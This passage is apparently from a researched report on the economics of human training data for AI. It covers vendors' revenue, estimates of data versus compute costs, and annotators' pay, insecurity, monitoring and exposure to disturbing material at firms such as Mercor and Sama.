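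Gross revenue is what customers pay before the vendor pays its annotators. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the documents, puts the annotators' share at about two-thirds. Sacra puts it at 60% to 70%. Mercor's gross margin, the part left after direct costs such as annotators' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

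Mercor's own figures fit this. Two-thirds of $614 million, spread over the half-year, is about $2.3 million a day. In a May engineering post on Mercor's website, *When you go from $2 million a month to $2 million*, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) say the company pays a total of over $2 million a day to the more than 30,000 people who work in a given week. That averages around $470 a week each, so many of them presumably work part-time.

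The margin isn't all profit, because Mercor also has to pay for staff, offices and computing. The company reports spending three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). But Mercor expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If annotators' pay remained the main direct cost, they would receive at most 44% of the bill in 2030. At that margin, the WebGPT comparisons in the first table would cost the developer $371,000 instead of $251,000, with no change in hourly pay.

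Other vendors are also large:

- Handshake began as a job site for college graduates and moved into AI training in 2025. The Information reports that its gross annualised revenue from this work has risen to nearly $1 billion, from $550 million in January 2026 and at most $10 million a year earlier.
- Surge AI, which supplied most of WebGPT's annotators, had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024.
- Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*.

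These figures add up to only a rough total, since some are annualised figures from 2026 and others are revenue for a whole earlier year. In *A Stargate for Data*, the former OpenAI researcher willdepue estimates that developers now spend roughly $7 billion a year across all vendors. He doesn't explain how he reached this number, but it is plausible, since Mercor, Handshake and Surge AI account for about $4.2 billion on the figures above, before counting Scale AI and many smaller companies.

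He also expects the total to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to almost double every year. The forecast depends on models continuing to need more data as they improve, and on developers coming to spend about as much on data as on computing power. A cheaper substitute for human work, or a more efficient way of learning from it, could make the forecast far too high.

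The $7 billion understates the industry's total spending on human data because it excludes developers' internal work, such as the time researchers spend on guidelines and calibration. It also can't be broken down by developer. Mercor's documents imply that foundation-model companies paid Mercor about $560 million in half a year, but they don't show how much each company paid.

### How much of this is chatbot preference data?

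Comparing chatbot answers probably accounts for a small part of what customers pay annotation vendors, although vendors don't publish a breakdown. Foody describes Mercor's business as evaluation, post-training and practice environments for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with software instead of only answering questions. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had recreated hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. A customer who pays for a simulated accounting system is buying human work, but that work doesn't involve choosing between two chatbot answers.

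willdepue similarly sees the market tilting away from unskilled labelling and towards experts' workflows, live environments and evaluations that need rare knowledge. These are also more expensive per item, so revenue can rise quickly even if the number of items falls.

At $12.82 each, $7 billion would buy about 546 million comparisons, more than 25,000 times as many as WebGPT collected. Tülu 3, the open recipe described in the first section, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs. Even if people had judged all of them as carefully as WebGPT's annotators did, the work would have cost about $3.8 million. Large developers may collect many more than Tülu 3 did, and they repeat the process for each new model, but comparisons alone seem unlikely to account for most of the market.

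The growth of annotation vendors is poor evidence that how chatbots talk increasingly depends on paid judgements of tone and style. Developers could be spending far more on human expertise overall while spending the same, or less, on comparisons of ordinary answers.

### Does human data cost more than computing power?

Zhu and Kang argue that human data probably costs more than the computing used to train leading models. They compared the estimated 2024 revenue of major data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the reported computing costs of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Grok 2. The total for human data was about 3.1 times that for computing.

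The ratio compares all of the vendors' revenue for the year with the computing cost of only the final training run of each released model. Some of that revenue paid for work on experiments, evaluations and unreleased models, and some came from companies whose models aren't included in the computing cost. Google, for example, was a customer of Scale AI, but Zhu and Kang's list includes no Gemini model. Zhu and Kang say in a footnote that the computing cost excludes building data centres and the research that comes before the final run.

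In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for smaller experiments, machine-written training data, basic research and models that OpenAI didn't release. The estimated total is more than twice the combined 2024 revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which was about $2.1 billion from all their customers.

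Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Suppose the companies in Zhu and Kang's comparison all divided their computing budgets as one of these three developers did. The ratio of 3.1 would change as follows once the total for computing included research:

| Developer | Final runs as a share of research computing | Human data relative to all research computing |
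|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 0.30 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 0.38 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 0.70 |

Human data costs less than computing in all three cases. The shares are uncertain, and MiniMax's is high partly because of a video model, but the two totals would be equal only if final runs made up nearly a third of research computing.

Including developers' internal data work would raise the estimated cost of human data. Zhu and Kang's narrower comparison could still suit a different question, because a company that already knows which training recipe works can skip most of the experiments and pay mainly for the final run. But it could also skip most of the data used in those experiments. The fair comparison would then be between the cost of the data used in one model and the cost of the computing used to train it, and large developers don't publish the data cost.

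Zhu and Kang examine two smaller cases. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in computing and used around 140,000 training problems. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, cost $360 in computing and used 600 examples. Zhu and Kang assume a person would charge $100 per item.

| Model | Computing | Data at $100 an item | Ratio | Price at which the two would be equal |
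|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | $500,000 | $14 million | 28 | $3.57 an item |
| SkyRL-SQL | $360 | $60,000 | 167 | $0.60 an item |

The final column shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact price. Zhu and Kang point out that even at a tenth of the assumed price, $10 an item, the data would cost more than the computing in both cases.

The bigger problem is that $14 million is what MiniMax would have spent if it had paid people to produce the data, not what it spent. Zhu and Kang say their price applies to items labelled by a person and not to ones copied from another model. The $500,000 is also a tiny part of MiniMax's computing budget. Denain and Wu put the company's research computing at $141 million over a year, including about $32 million for final runs. The hypothetical data bill would be less than half the cost of the final runs and a tenth of the year's total.

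Zhu and Kang also report that data-labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The 88-fold figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which one tiny but fast-growing company can dominate. It almost certainly isn't the growth in the vendors' combined revenue, because Scale AI and Surge AI alone earned about $2.1 billion in 2024, and 88-fold growth to that amount would imply only $24 million in 2023. Zhu and Kang attribute most of the growth to Mercor, but Sacra puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $35 million at the end of 2024, too little to move the total much. Zhu and Kang don't expect such rates to continue.

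Spending on human data in 2024 was probably more than the cost of the final runs but less than that of all research computing. Zhu and Kang's most useful recommendation is that organisations which track the inputs to AI should also track human data. With better records, nobody would have to infer a developer's spending from its suppliers' revenue.

### Paying the authors of pretraining text

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) also conclude that data should cost more than computing, but their argument is about pretraining, for which developers mostly use text they haven't paid for. They ask what it would cost to pay people to write that text from scratch.

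The estimate is deliberately low. It assumes that writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This comes to about $2.14 per thousand words, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words. At that rate, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost about $86,000 to write, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing.

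Kandpal and Raffel applied these rates to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and compared the results with the estimated cost of training each model. They summarise the text as costing 10 to 1,000 times as much as training. The figure was 300 times for GPT-4 and 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3, which falls outside that range because it was unusually cheap to train. Of ten organisations that had recently trained large models, eight would have had to spend more than 10% of a year's revenue on the text, and three would have had to spend more than their entire revenue for the year.

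The assumptions about speed and pay underestimate the cost of careful writing. WebGPT's annotators spent 15 minutes on each demonstration, long enough to type 450 words at 30 words a minute, but their answers were only about a paragraph long. They must have spent most of that time searching, reading and thinking.

However, the cost of writing a text again may differ from what its author is owed or what a buyer would pay. Most people wrote their web pages for reasons other than training models, and they could license the same text to several developers. If ten developers shared the cost of one collection, each would pay a tenth. A developer that had to pay would also buy less text and choose it more carefully. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which a model lost little quality when it trained four times on the same text instead of once on four times as much. Buying a quarter of the text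 would lower GPT-4's ratio from 300 to 75, which is still very large.

Kandpal and Raffel discuss two further objections. One is that a language model is like a software engineer who learns a programming language from a blog post and earns a promotion. Nobody thinks the engineer owes the blogger money. The analogy is reasonable for a single reader, but less convincing for a company that copies trillions of words to build a product that may compete with the people who wrote them.

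The other objection is that only the richest companies could train large models if payment were compulsory. Kandpal and Raffel's own figures support this, so they suggest alternatives to paying everyone in advance, such as royalties from a model's revenue or wider use of text whose authors have already given permission.

Their argument is about what developers should pay, whereas Zhu and Kang's is about what developers do pay, so the two ratios can't be added together or used to confirm each other. Annotators work to order for an agreed price, and the dispute is usually about whether that price is fair. People who write web pages normally haven't agreed to any terms.

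### Who is priced out

A bill of $251,000 is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, but it may exceed a university group's budget for the whole project. An experiment can now be expensive even when the computing is cheap. Almost any researcher can afford SkyRL-SQL's $360, but far fewer can afford $60,000 for specially written examples.

Small developers who want to serve speakers of many languages need comparisons in each language, because comparisons of English answers can't show whether a Yoruba answer sounds polite. Ten sets of WebGPT's size and price, one per language, would cost $2.5 million.

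Some of the experiments on "delve" proposed at the end of the previous section are still affordable. If the first experiment asks people in Nigeria, India and the United States to make 5,000 comparisons per country, and each takes a minute because the answers are short, it would cost about $19,000 at $50 an hour and the same vendor's share. Chooi's more ambitious proposal needs a separate training set from each community. Three sets of 19,600 comparisons would cost $754,000 at ten minutes each, or $75,000 at one minute each, plus the cost of training the models. A determined group could raise $75,000, but the judgements would be more hurried.

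Open preference datasets save money because many researchers can use annotations that were paid for once. Singhal and colleagues and Bu and colleagues, who studied length bias, both trained reward models on WebGPT's comparisons without paying anyone to repeat 3,270 hours of work. ODIN reused OpenAssistant's data in the same way. Kandpal and Raffel cite OpenAssistant and WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, as examples of data whose contributors agreed to its collection. WildChat supplies realistic prompts, but a researcher would still have to find someone to judge the answers.

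Free comparisons have limitations that developers could avoid by paying for new data. Many compare answers from obsolete models, so a reward model trained on them may misjudge newer answers. They also reflect the preferences of whoever supplied them, such as the LMArena voters who favoured unsafe answers over refusals. The largest developers can keep buying new, private data. willdepue expects this to become a lasting competitive advantage and to make leading models less alike, because until now those models have mostly learned from the same internet.

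Smaller developers increasingly use AI feedback instead of human annotation because it costs far less per comparison. But a researcher studying whether Nigerian, Indian and American annotators choose differently can't substitute a language model's judgements for theirs. The study also needs pairs of answers that differ in a single word, which a general-purpose dataset is unlikely to contain.

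## Pay and working conditions

Roughly two-thirds of what developers pay Mercor goes to its annotators. Whether annotators end up with a decent job depends on five conditions, which can vary independently:

- *Hourly pay* is what an annotator earns for each hour that the vendor counts as work.
- *Unpaid time* is whatever else the job requires, such as waiting for tasks, reading instructions and taking qualification tests.
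- *Security of work* is how far an annotator can count on having tasks next week at the same rate.
- *Control and surveillance* concern who decides how and how fast the annotator works, and how closely the vendor watches.
- *Exposure* is contact with disturbing material, such as descriptions of child abuse.

A lawyer who does annotation for $150 an hour may wait days for a task, lose the project overnight and work under software that times every pause. Annotators employed in an office on a monthly salary may avoid most of these problems, but they may earn very little and spend the day reading about torture.

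### Less than $2 an hour in Kenya

The most famous report on annotators' pay is TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (January 2023). It covers workers in Kenya who labelled text for OpenAI through Sama, an outsourcing company that is now liquidating, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). TIME reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance.

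According to BigDATAwire, most of the workers earned a salary of $170 a month plus bonuses of up to $70, and could earn more for accuracy and speed. On nine-hour shifts they took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or $1.44 if they exceeded all their targets. Assuming 20 shifts a month, the salary alone comes to 94 cents an hour before tax and the full bonus raises it to $1.33, so even the lowest reported rate seems to include the bonus.

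These workers helped build a tool that detects toxic content, rather than comparing chatbot answers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text snippets, some of which described murder, torture and the sexual abuse of children in graphic detail. MobileSyrup notes that OpenAI confirmed the purpose of the work and that the tool later became part of ChatGPT.

TIME's findings are strong evidence of low pay in one part of ChatGPT's production, but they don't establish what OpenAI's suppliers paid workers to compare answers, a task that teaches a chatbot how to talk. The workers in this project classified text, for example by marking violent passages to help a filter recognise violence. Because the project didn't involve writing or ranking answers, the findings also don't support the theory that African annotators caused ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve".

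### Advertised rates for experts

Vendors now offer far more to people with professional qualifications. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters advertised that rate for attorneys. The highest figure is in the title of *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

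AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a broader picture of pay than journalists, who tend to pick the most striking rates. It uses advertisements from vendors' public job boards between 7 November and 4 December 2026. On 4 December, 3,988 open roles stated an hourly rate. The site calculates a median rate for each vendor in each field. The table shows the highest and lowest of these medians, for roles anywhere in the world.

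| Field | Highest vendor median | Lowest vendor median | Vendors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Location explains some of these differences. For law, medicine and finance taken together, Surge AI advertised the highest median pay, $300. The lowest median was $12 worldwide and $24 for roles open to US residents, so restricting the comparison to those roles cuts the ratio from 25 to 1 to 12.5 to 1. Across all kinds of work, the typical ratio between the best- and worst-paying vendors was 3.8 worldwide and 4.35 for roles open to US residents. Vendors may want very different work within one field, though. Law, for example, could include both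 checking a chatbot's summary of a lease and writing a difficult legal problem.

AITraining.jobs is a job board, so it benefits when high rates attract applicants. Its pay figures also can't include roles that don't state their pay, which may pay less. Above all, an advertised rate doesn't guarantee any hours. The $400 rate that PYMNTS found is nearly three times the highest vendor median for law, and it isn't clear how many lawyers have earned it, or for how long.

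Vendors' own averages are also a poor guide to what contractors earn. Foody said in September 2025 that Mercor's average pay was $95 an hour, against about $30 at Scale AI and Surge AI, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. But the totals Mercor gave the next month work out to about $350 a week per contractor, which is less than four hours' work at $95. Either the average contractor had very few paid hours, or most of the hours went to people on much lower rates.

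Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors have no set hours, with some working 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. Four fifths of the 30,000 people Mercor hired in 2025 were in the United States.

### Who takes the work

According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people who take expert work are professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, employees who want a second income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Some of Mercor's contractors used to work at Goldman Sachs or McKinsey, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Many people therefore take expert work because they couldn't find enough work in their own profession, even though the advertised rates suggest a seller's market.

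A good education doesn't guarantee expert pay. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 data workers on European platforms, many of them highly educated. The researcher found that they were often migrants or people caring for relatives, who may have trouble getting an ordinary job.

Pay differs most between countries. *An AI job boom?* (Yang 2026) draws on interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia. People with a PhD or similar qualification, typically in rich countries, can earn A$400–800 an hour on expert tasks, but these tasks are rare. Most of the interviewees did general work, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, and normally received A$6 a day or less. At that rate, they would need at least 66 days to earn what the lowest-paid expert task pays in an hour. Ten interviews can't establish typical pay in either country, and drawing boxes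 is not chatbot annotation, but the example shows how widely incomes vary within "data work".

Yang also found that companies recruit disabled people through local government schemes, partly because these workers are less likely to quit a job that may be their last resort.

### A survey of American data workers

The most detailed figures on conditions in the United States come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, which the union released on 30 September 2025 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). The union, part of the Communications Workers of America, organises contractors who work on Google products, and TechEquity is an advocacy organisation. Both campaign for better conditions, and the report ends with a list of demands.

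Between April and July 2025, researchers surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. They included people who evaluate chatbots, but also content moderators and people who rate Google's search results.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Pay | Median of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week |
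| Waiting for tasks | 66% wait at least three hours a week and 26% more than eight; only 30% receive pay when there are no tasks |
| Training | Unpaid for 26% of respondents, and for 56% of independent contractors |
| Qualification tests | Unpaid for 53% |
| Suspension | 31% had experienced one, usually without pay |
| Standards for staying in good standing | Very unclear to 36%, somewhat unclear to 50%, completely clear to 14% |

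The report converts the median pay and hours into $22,620 a year, assuming 52 weeks of work. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Independent contractors had a higher median wage than part-time employees, about $21 against $14.60, but the contractors' figure is based on only 21 answers. Contractors also lack an employee's legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay.

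These percentages describe the people who answered, not American data workers in general. The researchers tested the survey on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to take part. The wage figure comes from 137 answers. The report also has inconsistencies, such as giving the share of independent contractors as both 19% and 23%.

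Even a biased sample can show that a practice exists, and many respondents at different vendors described unpaid waiting and testing. The survey's median of $15 doesn't contradict Foody's $95, because the survey reached relatively few people at Mercor. Both figures come from interested parties, and they cover different parts of the market.

### From the advertised rate to effective pay

An annotator can calculate what the work really pays by counting all the hours:

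$$\text{effective pay} = \text{hourly rate} \times \frac{\text{paid hours}}{\text{paid hours} + \text{unpaid hours}}.$$

A worker who earns the survey's median rate of $15 an hour and works the median 29 hours makes $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting a week reduce the effective rate to $13.59 an hour, and eight reduce it to $11.76.

When workers earn close to the minimum wage, even a little unpaid time can push their effective pay below it. Kirn Gill, who rates search results through Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he earned $14 an hour in Missouri, where the minimum was then $13.75. In a week with 29 paid hours, just over half an hour of unpaid waiting would take his effective pay below the minimum, although the law may not count such waiting as work. Only 22 of the survey's respondents had ever calculated their effective pay, but 73% of those believed it had fallen below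 the minimum wage at some point.

Unpaid time also reduces experts' pay, especially on short projects. Suppose an annotator accepts a project advertised at $50 an hour. She spends 6 unpaid hours applying, taking the tests and reading the instructions. Each week she then works 20 paid hours and spends another 5 unpaid hours at her computer waiting for tasks. Counting all her hours, she earns about $32 an hour if the project lasts one week and about $39 if it lasts ten.

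| Project ends after | Earnings | All hours | Effective pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $1,000 | 31 | $32 |
| 4 weeks | $4,000 | 106 | $38 |
| 12 weeks | $12,000 | 306 | $39 |

If she had also spent 10 hours on tests for projects that never gave her any work, she would effectively earn $24 an hour on the one-week project and $38 on the 12-week one. Vendors can advertise the same $50 in every case. Vendors that don't pay for test time also have little reason to limit how many people take a test.

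It isn't always clear which hours count as work. Someone who has to refresh a page every minute is clearly working, but someone who cooks dinner while listening for a notification has given up less of their time. The calculation also leaves out the holiday pay, sick pay and insurance that an employee might receive.

Some tasks pay nothing if the annotator fails. A former Outlier annotator described a project that gave people two hours to make a model misbehave and paid them only if they succeeded. At a nominal $50 an hour, someone who succeeded half the time would earn an average of $25 an hour. Telus might pay a worker for only the five minutes it allowed for reviewing a video, even if the review took ten. Yang found that Chinese platforms often pay only after an assessor has accepted the work, so the annotator bears the risk of rejection.

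### How projects start, pause and vanish

Most of what outsiders know about life on an expert project comes from the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 data workers for a 2026 article in The Verge, which Longreads later featured. People across the industry described a similar cycle to him:

1. A developer discovers that its model is weak at chemistry, for instance, and asks a vendor for training data.
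2. The vendor recruits chemists, who work until they have produced a first batch.
3. Work pauses while the developer finds out how the batch affects the model.
4. The developer asks for slightly different data. If the new tasks take longer, the vendor's original price is now too low, so it cuts pay or tells people to work faster.
5. After the next batch, the developer may change its requirements again, move to another vendor or stop.

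Annotators are therefore idle while the developer decides what it needs. Vendors may not know what it will need either. A senior employee at one vendor told Dzieza that customers give vendors little information, and that a purchase can fall through after the vendor has trained a thousand people.

One of Dzieza's interviewees, a writer he calls Katya, joined a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal chatbot answers and rubrics. Mercor paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer, to judge conversations between users and chatbots, came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before an introductory call. On a later project, she did work similar to the first but also had to find requests that the model would fail, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly every Mercor annotator Dzieza spoke to said projects became more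 demanding and paid less as they went on.

These people were not a random sample, and unhappy annotators may be keener to talk to a journalist. But Mercor doesn't dispute that the work is insecure. Its spokesperson told Dzieza that projects can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. Mercor also warns on a help page that it may automatically revoke a contract before the annotator starts, for example after a failed background check.

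Other vendors don't always announce that the work has ended. Annotators on Surge AI's platform, DataAnnotation, may log in one day and find no tasks. This is common enough to have a nickname, "the dash of death".

### The pay cut on a Meta project

The clearest example of a sudden pay cut is a Mercor project called Musen, which ended in November 2025. Forbes (2025) spoke to five of its contractors, who reviewed short videos from Facebook and Instagram to train AI to identify people and products. Business Insider reports that contractors also ranked the output of different models, which is closer to chatbot annotation. Mercor didn't officially name the customer, but contractors said they were told it was Meta. More than 5,000 people worked on the project at its peak.

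Mercor cancelled Musen shortly after managers had said it would continue until at least December. Soon afterwards, it invited contractors to join a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21, a cut of 24%. Forbes gives the cut as a third in its article's URL.

A contractor who had worked on both projects told Business Insider that the tasks were the same. Mercor called the information "inaccurate" without saying what was wrong, and said it had always made clear that the work was temporary. In its email to contractors, Mercor presented Nova's lower rate as a trade-off for steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours.

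Moving from Musen to Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21, could have been reasonable for some people. According to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, contractors had complained of pauses and reduced hours on Musen. But someone who had worked 20 hours a week there would need more than 26 on Nova to earn the same $420, and the offer didn't guarantee that many. Dzieza found that $16 was also below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at that rate if they wished.

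### Control and surveillance

Annotators can usually choose when to work, but when tasks are scarce, those who don't start quickly may get none. On one of Katya's projects, managers would announce that tasks were coming in half an hour, and everyone stopped what they were doing to get some before they ran out. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she and others left their computers on overnight and started at 3 am when well-paid work appeared.

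Vendors also control the pace of work. Mercor has annotators install a program called Insightful, which tracks their computer activity to the second. If they haven't typed for a few minutes, it prompts them to say whether they are working, and Mercor can deduct time that it classifies as unproductive. A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris switched the program off while he read instructions, because he feared losing his place if he exceeded the target time. He wasn't paid for that reading, and leaving it out of his recorded times could make an unrealistic target seem achievable.

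A retail specialist on another project had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. She turned off the monitoring and asked chatbots for help, although data vendors strictly forbid this. Repeatedly cutting target times makes that rule harder to follow. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that agencies with more than 10,000 contractors check for such shortcuts, and that several people hired to help train ChatGPT lost their jobs over them.

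Annotators can struggle to learn from their mistakes when they don't know how the vendor judges their work. A former Outlier annotator with business expertise said that a reviewer who lacked that expertise had marked their work down, and that managers advised completing more tasks to raise the average instead of appealing. Yang's interviewees didn't know whether a person or an AI system had assessed their work.

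Annotators are closely watched and often aren't allowed to talk about their work. Advisor Perspectives describes "hefty non-disclosure agreements", and vendors commonly give projects code names and hide the customer's identity. This secrecy protects customers' commercial secrets, but annotators benefit less from a project they can't describe in a job application, and they are in a weak position to ask for more money when they can't compare experiences. Vendors also hold a lot of information about their annotators. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports on lawsuits against Mercor over its handling of that data.

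### Disturbing material

The four Sama workers whom TIME interviewed said that labelling text had left them "mentally scarred", and one had recurring visions after reading a graphic description of bestiality. Three said Sama expected them to read 150 to 250 passages a day, while Sama put the number at 70. Over a nine-hour shift, that is one passage every two to four minutes by the workers' count, or about every eight minutes by Sama's.

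The four interviews show that text alone can cause such harm, but they are too few to show how common it was among Sama's workers.

People who train chatbots encounter similar material, because a developer may want to test how its model responds to someone who describes abuse or asks for help with violence. In the US survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could decline such work or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign. A Telus worker who had watched videos of people dying said that opting out might leave them with no tasks.

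In the survey, 62% of respondents said their employer provided no mental health services. Another 22% had access to online therapy and 11% to paid "wellness time". Only 1% had a limit on how long they could spend on sensitive content. Such a limit would reduce exposure instead of treating its effects.

Expert and creative uses of AI also expose annotators to difficult material. Rojas reports in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that people must sort and annotate thousands of crime scene photographs for a model to learn to write autopsy reports. This kind of work generally pays only a few dollars.

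### What annotators value

Many workers who criticise these jobs want to keep them. Respondents to the US survey liked working from home and choosing their hours. This flexibility matters most to those who can't easily do an ordinary job because of illness, disability or caring responsibilities. One worker had moved to online work after catching Covid three times at a workplace. A third of respondents reported a disability, but only 3 of the 42 who answered a question about workplace adjustments for it had received any.

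They also valued their colleagues and took pride in their work. A GlobalLogic annotator had enjoyed becoming skilled at judging a chatbot's accuracy, tone and grammar, until the company began giving her different tasks each day that made little use of those skills. Asked about benefits, 63% of survey respondents wanted paid wellness time, 51% wanted better health insurance and 35% wanted the right to opt out of sensitive content.

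The work pays some experts well. A playwright told Dzieza that they made $10,000 a month from it. Katya's first project also paid well, and she had fun testing the models. She said it was "like having a real job". After several pauses and cancellations, and an offer of $16 an hour on Nova, she applied to work in a coffee shop, where she would at least know her hours each week.

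## Who is responsible for annotators' conditions

Annotators' pay and hours usually depend on at least two companies. The developer decides what work it wants and how much to spend on it, and the data vendor decides whom to hire and on what terms. When conditions are bad, each company can blame the other, and annotators may have no clear legal claim against either.

### From developer to annotator

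Some vendors, such as Sama in Nairobi, had offices and employed annotators. Others run online platforms, such as Scale AI's Outlier or Surge AI's DataAnnotation, and mostly treat annotators as independent contractors. A vendor can also pass work to a subcontractor or staffing agency, which may become the annotators' legal employer and takes a share of the price.

| | Developer | Vendor with an office | Vendor with an online platform |
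|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Agrees a price with the vendor | Sets salaries and bonuses | Sets a rate for each project |
| Pace | Sets volumes and deadlines | Sets shifts and daily targets | Sets target times, often with monitoring software |
| Rules | Writes most of the guidelines | Trains annotators and checks their work | Tests, reviews and suspends annotators |
| Legal employer | Seldom | Usually | Often says that it isn't one |

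The developer can lower annotators' pay without discussing it. In the WebGPT estimate from the section on costs, a developer pays $12.82 for a ten-minute comparison and the annotator gets $8.33 of it, or $50 an hour. Suppose the developer adds a step to the guidelines, so each comparison takes 15 minutes, but keeps the price the same. If the vendor still pays $50 an hour, the annotator gets $12.50 and the vendor has 32 cents left for everything else. To keep its original share, the vendor has to cut the rate to about $33 an hour.

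Annotators often can't complain to the developer because they don't know who it is. Outsourcing companies frequently sign contracts that limit what they can say about their customers. The sociologist Antonio Casilli calls the result a "circle of invisibility" in a Rest of World article that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2025) summarises. Even the companies that use these workers sometimes don't know how many they have.

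### The charge of exploitation

The charge that developers exploit annotators needs four factual premises and a moral one:

1. Annotators' work creates a great deal of value.
2. Annotators receive little of it.
3. They accept this because they lack good alternatives.
4. The buyer could pay much more.
5. It is wrong to use people's lack of alternatives to pay them far less than one could easily afford.

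Annotators as a group create a lot of value. Their work helped train a small InstructGPT model whose answers people preferred to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. But the pretraining text, the computing power and the researchers also contributed, and there is no agreed way to divide the credit. Any one annotator adds very little, because the vendor can usually find another. Wages in a competitive market tend to follow what one more worker adds, so low pay alone doesn't show that somebody has taken what annotators were owed.

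Whether annotators receive little depends on the comparison. Mercor gives annotators roughly two-thirds of what its customers pay. But annotators' pay is tiny next to the value of the companies that buy the work, and the Kenyans who labelled text for OpenAI took home about $2 an hour at most.

The usual reply to the charge is that these jobs are better than anything else the same people could get. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes the best evidence for this, a randomised trial by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar. The trial randomly assigned 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training course to training alone, training with a referral for a job at Sama, or a comparison group. Relative to the comparison group, training with a referral raised monthly earnings by 37% overall and by 60% among women, and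 lowered unemployment by 10 percentage points. People who received only the training had gained nothing after two and a half years, so the benefit apparently came from access to the job. Sama's pay was about $301 a month with benefits, roughly 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage.

The trial is much better evidence than Sama's own claims about its former workers, since only 32% of the alumni sampled in a 2016 audit had completed the company's follow-up survey. But it concerned salaried office jobs, so it can't show whether platform work with unpaid waiting also beats the alternatives. Higher earnings also don't measure psychological harm. And people who left Sama during the study left one at a time, so finding other work would have been easier for them than after a mass layoff.

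The trial also partly supports the charge. If a referral to a single employer raises earnings by 37%, most applicants evidently have no other offer as good, and an employer who knows this can pay them less than it would pay people with more choice.

Based on the same figures, a large buyer could probably afford to pay more. At $301 a month, wages for the 1,108 people whose jobs Sama cut in April 2026 would have come to about $4 million a year, and doubling their pay would have added another $4 million. That is a very small sum for Meta, the customer. Sama might not have been able to afford the increase unless Meta paid it more, so it matters a great deal which company is responsible.

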